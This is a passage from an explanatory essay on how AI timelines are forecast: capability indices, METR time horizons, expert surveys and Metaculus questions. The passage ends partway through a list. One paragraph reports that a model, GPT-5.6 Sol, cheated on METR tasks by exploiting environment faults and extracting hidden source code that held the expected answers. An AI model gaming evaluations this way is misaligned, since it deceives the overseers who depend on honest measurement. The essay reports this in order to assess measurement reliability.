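The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to combine old and new benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all 41 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Overview*, but enough have been tested on overlapping sets for a statistical model to estimate which benchmarks are harder.

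Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the original ARC-AGI puzzles and a machine-learning test called WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model with a capability score (ECI) of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

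Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14. At that pace, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months and on WeirdML in almost two and a half years. The same rate of progress would therefore look sudden or gradual depending on the benchmark.

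This makes the ECI a better record of progress than any single test, but no score on its scale marks human-level performance. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are conventions, and under an earlier convention GPT-5 scored 2.7. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number".

A forecaster can still pick a threshold, but nothing in the index favours one over another. If ECI scores rise by 14.5 points a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, they would reach 180 in the autumn of 2027 and 200 in early 2029.

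Giving the benchmarks to people wouldn't fully solve this. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Both work because the test-takers are similar enough that a person or model who does well on one test tends to do well on others. But people and AI models have different strengths, so a typical adult's position on the ECI would depend heavily on which benchmarks it included.

Lewis also doubts that equal steps on the ECI are equal gains in ability. The size of a step depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, which has the same form for every benchmark. He suggests that the faster growth since 2024 may partly come from the tests. Around that time, researchers introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the new models are strong. These benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. He says the evidence for this explanation is far from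 conclusive.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes people. It finds the task length at which an AI system starts to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

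METR measures human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. When there is no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time taken in quality checks.

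METR then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve through the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and another at 80%. With the slope written as s, the curve is:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^s)
```

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two readings are enough to recover the slope:

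```
0.8       = 1 / (1 + (27 / 289)^s)
s         = log(0.25) / log(27 / 289)     ≈ 0.58

8 hours   : 1 / (1 + (480 / 289)^0.58)    ≈ 43% success
7 minutes : 1 / (1 + (7 / 289)^0.58)      ≈ 90% success
```

The curve is shallow, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5 would complete about two in five tasks that take a person a working day, but it would fail a tenth of those that take seven minutes. Its 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date for any given task length by about 14 months.

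A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system works alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest.

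The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but it doesn't define a human level. METR counts only successful attempts, so a task's length is based on people who finished it, and people as a group have no upper limit on the scale. Individuals do fail, however, and Lewis puts the contractors' 50% horizon at about an hour and a half. AI passed that in 2025, but nobody concluded that it could replace software engineers. A forecaster therefore needs some other way to choose the task length that counts as human-level.

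### How firm the readings are

METR needs both tasks that a model finds easy and tasks that are too hard for it, and it is running out of hard ones for the best models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double its predecessor's, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, which equals about 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying that "extremely noisy" should be taken literally when applied to such measurements. In May, METR warned that it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

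Cheating made the next reading worse. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
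| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 18 months of progress if the figure doubles every four months. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the conclusion isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

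Task-length estimates also depend on the method used. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, the estimate fell to 293.

The growth rate is more stable than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than the experts they represent. At the recent pace, that would make a forecast date about five months earlier or later. The growth rate might change too if more skilled people attempted the harder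 tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether they had.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI system can complete may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

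The timing of the gains suggests that this does not explain much of the trend. Lee's figures put GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024 and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. The first increase, across the stretch Fithian considers easy, implies a doubling every six months. The second, across a harder stretch, implies one about every three and a half months, or every five if Opus 4.6's true value is at the bottom of its confidence interval.

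Lewis explains that speed-up differently. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take a person seconds, and he argues that longer tasks separate models more sharply because one wrong step can spoil the whole attempt. A model that improved steadily would therefore appear to speed up when it moved from the short tasks to the long ones. He also found that fitting one curve to both kinds of task can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, its horizon falls by about 25%.

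Lewis thinks nobody should read horizons as amounts of capability, because Opus 4.6's measured gain over Opus 4.5 was 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes that all earlier work on AI had produced. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, exponential growth in the horizon would be roughly linear growth in ability.

Relabelling the axis doesn't change when a trend crosses a given point on it. The choice of scale therefore affects a forecast date only through the forecaster's decisions about which curve to extend as a straight line and where on the axis to put human level.

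### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark most of the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks have little in common with real jobs. Hardly any of them involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that the worker can't undo. He also objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the premise that the time a human takes is a good measure of how hard a problem is for a machine.

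METR agrees with much of the criticism about realism. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. It compares its contractors to new hires who don't know the project. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks from their usual work. An eight-hour task on METR's scale may take someone who knows the code less than an hour.

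The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizons for two kinds of work differ by a factor of 1,000, AI reaches the same task length in one 3.3 years after the other if horizons double every four months, and almost six years after if they double every seven months.

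Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with recent data from OpenAI's and Google's own use of their models on real research tasks, and finds much shorter horizons on those tasks. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. If he is right, horizons grow at different rates on clean and real tasks, and the gap between the dates they imply keeps widening. But four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

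METR updated its time horizon chart in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models were weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

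Those results don't show how far behind the models are. Models that produce no useful designs could need one more improvement or twenty. Benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of their scales.

### From a horizon to a threshold

To get a year from METR's trend, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be. Daniel Kokotajlo has done this more explicitly than most. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. He forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

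Kokotajlo had required an 80% horizon of three years of human work. In April 2026 he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The effect of that change alone is easy to calculate:

```
doublings saved = log(3) / log(2)   ≈ 1.6
months saved    = 1.6 × 4           ≈ 6
```

His median date moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower requirement accounts for roughly a third of the shift. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, adopted METR's January task suite and added three new models to the data.

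A simple exponential shows how the two main changes compare. The table below starts from the 27 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.5 at 80% and counts 2,000 working hours in a year:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 75 months | 55 months |
| One year | 67 months | 48 months |

If the requirement stays at three years, the faster doubling brings the date forward by 20 months, more than three times as much as lowering the requirement does. These waits are longer than Kokotajlo's own because in his model progress speeds up as AI contributes to research. Much of his change of mind therefore came from measurements. The part that came from lowering the requirement rested on an impression, since no measurement showed that one year of work was enough or that three years was too much.

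Other thresholds give different dates. Lewis notes that some people treat a one-month horizon as the important threshold, while forecasts from Kokotajlo's group have used requirements as high as 125 years. The longer horizon is 1,500 times the shorter one, a difference of 10.6 doublings. Even at four months per doubling, that separates the dates by three and a half years, and at seven months by more than six.

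Kokotajlo's group has since become less confident in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and even whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, one doubling would make them twice as fast and a second would make them three times as fast.

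Uplift is closer to the event than task length is, since a company would decide whether to keep its engineers based on what they add, but it is harder to observe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR collected those figures through informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge how long their work would have taken without help. A forecaster still has to choose the uplift at which human engineers are no longer worth employing.

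The same investigation found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Part of it could also be an artefact of the tests, if newer ones separate strong models more sharply than older ones, as Lewis suspects for 2024. Within days of the investigation, Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts again. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI better than the best human researchers would exist before 2029. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every member of the group expects such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

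### What frequent measurement makes possible

Despite these problems, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Researchers observe the results directly, whereas Cotra had to infer her threshold from brains, genomes and evolution. They can also measure a new model within weeks or months, so someone who expects a four-month doubling can find out fairly soon if they are wrong.

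Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, tested their scenario's short-range forecasts against what happened in 2025. Progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That projection doesn't account for slower growth in computing power or extra help from AI.

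As with Cotra's model, a check like this tests the growth rate but not the threshold.

How far ahead a trend helps forecast progress also depends on whether AI can already do some of the work. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI systems already do at a basic level, but misleads for tasks they can't yet do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of AI capabilities that leaves out programming, mathematics and answering questions, so extending its entries would not have predicted the systems of 2025. Extending today's poor robotics results in a straight line could likewise put success decades or centuries away, a forecast he thinks would be just as wrong.

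For abilities that AI doesn't yet have, Erdil's estimate starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, as Cotra's lifetime anchor does. Developers can already use that much computation, so he concludes that AI still lacks an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one could take anywhere from the computation developers have already used, between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, up to 10^45 FLOP. On that assumption, he estimates at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

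## How the wording of a question moves the forecast year

A forecaster who has no metric can still get a date by surveying people. Respondents don't have to explain how they chose a year, but someone has to describe the event to them. When researchers give two similar groups different descriptions of the event at the same time, the gap between the answers shows how much the wording affects the date.

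### Several dates from one survey

The median of 2050 from the 100 most cited AI scientists comes from a question that Müller and Bostrom sent them in 2013. Their term for machines that match a typical human in most professions was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents were to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Three other groups answered the same question:

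| Group | Replies | Median for 10% | Median for 50% | Median for 90% | Mean for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited AI scientists | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

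The overall median is ten years earlier than the median for the most cited scientists, partly because people from the AGI conferences sent 42% of the replies. The means are much later than the medians because respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000. Someone quoting this survey could therefore honestly give 2040, 2050, 2072 or 2081 as the date for an even chance.

Respondents could also tick "never". For the 90% date, 28 did, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. They later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer anyway.

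A 2009 poll of 21 people at an AGI conference used three definitions of human-level AI. The dates for an even chance were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, ran a much larger test of wording in its 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. Some of them forecast HLMI, which here means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

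Both groups were told to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human matters in itself. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while full automation did not reach 50% until 2116.

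The same gap appears in every round:

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date for full automation in the first row follows from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for HLMI moved a year earlier, while the forecast for full automation moved about 26 years later.

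Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before forecasting full automation, respondents also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, or assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks don't.

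The survey's other answers count somewhat against the explanation about physical work. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, followed by one in science. They also expected it to take 17 years before machines could wire a new house, and 22 before they could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals.

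The wording matters much less for early dates. The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of only ten years.

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents now forecast HLMI in 18 years and full automation in 74. The gap in years had narrowed since 2023, but full automation was still about four times as far off as HLMI. These answers predate GPT-5 and later AI systems. They probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its invitees.

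Dates for HLMI from different surveys aren't directly comparable, because the definition varies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the H stood for "human-level". Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. That is easier than doing every task more cheaply than people, but it may be harder than Müller and Bostrom's version, which only required machines to match a typical human in most professions.

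### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

The group that named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, or about 2040, while the group that named probabilities reached it after 34, or about 2057. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. If they expect an even chance within 17 years, they should put the chance within 20 years at slightly more than half, but the group that named probabilities put it below half. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference in beliefs between the groups is an unlikely explanation.

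The researchers had seen the same effect in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year difference between the two forms is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That move still seems real, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts put HLMI earlier than the combined 2022 forecast did.

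The published year also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average all the curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%, so the result can be a year, such as 2047, that no respondent named. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a median, and suggests that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

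### A median that assumes the event will happen

The 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel assumes that most members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In answer to a separate question, the median expert considered this 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% removes the assumption:

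```
chance by 2039 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%
```

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, this happens in about 2057 or 2058. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. But it shows that 2050 isn't the year by which the panel gives AGI a 50% overall chance. Müller and Bostrom's medians have a milder version of the same problem, since they exclude everyone who ticked "never".

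The panel defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the institute's announcement instead defines it as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition sets a higher standard of skill and doesn't mention cost.

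A looser definition of AGI can lead some researchers to say it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. In the poll, AGI meant a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of the researchers thought it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The institute's experts had implied a chance of about 20% by 2039. The poll was small and took place five months later with different people, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. To isolate the effect of wording, a survey has to assign different wordings at random, as AI Impacts does.

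The options offered can also affect the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticises an earlier question in which the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A respondent who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have had to choose it.

The panel also answered questions about METR's time horizon. For these, the institute could define the event exactly, as an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The groups still disagreed, with a median year of 2028 for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

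The experts could soon find out who was right about AI time horizons. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The experts had almost eight months left to learn that progress was faster than they expected. They have no comparable measurement for checking whether 2050 is too late a forecast for human-level AI.

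### What holds back each Metaculus date

Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate forecasts, has two questions about general AI with detailed resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened). Anthony (2020) wrote the less demanding one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The word "weakly" was added later. Under the original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a system that met the criteria would have counted as an AGI.

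The weaker question used tests that a "typical college-educated human" could easily pass. The tests in the stronger question only had to be "completable by at least some humans", according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on the forecasting site Manifold.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
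| Language or knowledge | 90% on sentences that need common sense to interpret | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on a school mathematics exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Exploring all 24 rooms of an Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
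| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Median in October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions require one unified system to do everything. This rule and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* seem to be the main obstacles for the weaker question, though the evidence is thin. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave them as the reasons for betting against it. The weaker question also allows no more than nine of the mathematics exams in the system's training data, which may be another obstacle because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more.

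None of this looks like a deep limit on ability, given what GPT-6 Astra did with unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The date may depend mostly on whether anyone bothers to demonstrate a qualifying system, or whether a developer credibly claims to have one. The official date is when the system was first publicly described, even if judges only accept it later, so forecasters also have to allow for a retroactive decision. In October 2026 the lower quartile of the forecasts was 23 September 2026, which means the crowd was giving about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already been publicly described, unless some members had not updated their forecasts.

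For the stronger question, the main obstacle is probably the model car requirement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind other AI, so a system might do remote office jobs or help with science before it could meet this definition. But the definition may also be too easy to meet, because it doesn't require a system to work towards a goal over a long period or to have original scientific ideas. A machine could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The date could therefore be too late or too early for someone who wants to know when AI will replace office workers, depending on which of these abilities comes last.

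In a third Metaculus question, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI system that can assemble the car. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for the question about the car. Even so, it is odd for superintelligence to come before a system that only has to do what some humans can.

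The forecast date also moves when the event being forecast stays the same. The median for the stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030 in February 2025. It moved to July 2032 by that August and to June 2033 by the end of October. A year later, it had returned to 2030.

### What kind of evidence a survey gives

AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues are not aware of any special skill these researchers have at forecasting. The researchers' forecasts differ so widely that most of them can't be close to the truth. The large effects of wording are evidence that the average forecast is inaccurate too, although averaging many noisy guesses can give an accurate result. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a millionfold depending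 on how they were asked.

Surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues consider this normal for such a large mailing, where about 10% would be expected, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the method is much better than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. But who replies affects the forecast date, since respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

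Surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes. AI Impacts has kept its HLMI question nearly the same since 2016, so the forecast's move from 2061 to 2042 can't be a result of new wording. But the survey records only the year, not the reason for the change. Respondents may have decided that AI was improving faster, or that less improvement was needed.

The economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking about past progress. From about 2012, he asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and most saw no sign of acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

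The method has the advantage of relying on progress that researchers have already observed in their own field. But the pace may not stay constant. Most respondents to the 2023 survey thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first.

A share of the distance also means nothing without a scale. METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 35 months later. Suppose, only for illustration, that human level is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The share covered in those 35 months is then:

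```
counted in minutes   = (720 − 4) / (120,000 − 4)       ≈ 0.6%
counted in doublings = log(720 / 4) / log(120,000 / 4) ≈ 50%
```

The rest will take about 490 years if the horizon keeps gaining the same number of minutes each month, but just under three years if it keeps doubling at the same rate. Hanson's respondents could have been thinking of either kind of scale, or of something else, such as the number of unsolved problems in their field. His extrapolation is valid only if progress is steady on the scale they had in mind.

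## Arguments against naming a year, and the replies

Nobody has confirmed a threshold for human-level AI on any of the metrics forecasters use, and some critics think people should stop naming a year for its arrival. They cite the record of past predictions, but they also make arguments that would apply even to a forecaster with an excellent record in other fields.

### The record of past predictions

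Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the collection in *How We're Predicting AI* to examine whether experts are good at making such predictions. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The experts' dates hardly agreed, and gaps of fifty years were common.

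Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks, get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. People who predict the first human-level AI get no feedback before it arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, meaning steady work and money, from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who extrapolate from computing power therefore have to show that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often skipped this step. Yudkowsky has similar doubts about predicting when inventions will arrive.

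The dates did tend to fall 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those that had already failed.

The comparison with failed predictions is weak evidence. Only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures can't include a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050.

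Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they misread a column of their spreadsheet, and both accept this. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, not whether the person making it was an expert. Moravec, whose predicted dates moved from about 1984 to about 2030, appears on both sides of the comparison.

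Armstrong then repeated the analysis with predictors sorted by their field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* uses the same groups on a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions. Its medians are for the year by which people's statements implied that AI was more likely than not:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
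| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ a lot, although the medians for futurists and others are based on only six predictions each. The difference doesn't show that any group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts. People who choose to publish a prediction may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

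The tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead survived the correction in every group except "others". This is a reason to distrust a forecast of "about 20 years" that comes with no calculation. But it can't show that a particular forecast is wrong, because if human-level AI does arrive, a forecast of "about 20 years" made 20 years earlier will have been right.

A more personal accusation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the expected death, about 17% would have fallen within that range.

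The law also implies that older people predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017). Neither test rules out the weaker claim that most predictors expect to live to see AI. That would be unsurprising, since a 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years will usually expect to be alive then.

### Whether there is one event to date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the event itself. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, was a response to claims in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 was already AGI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

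1. An event is a useful milestone if people can tell when it happens and if it has immediate consequences.
2. No level of AI capability is so distinctive that everyone would recognise it as AGI.
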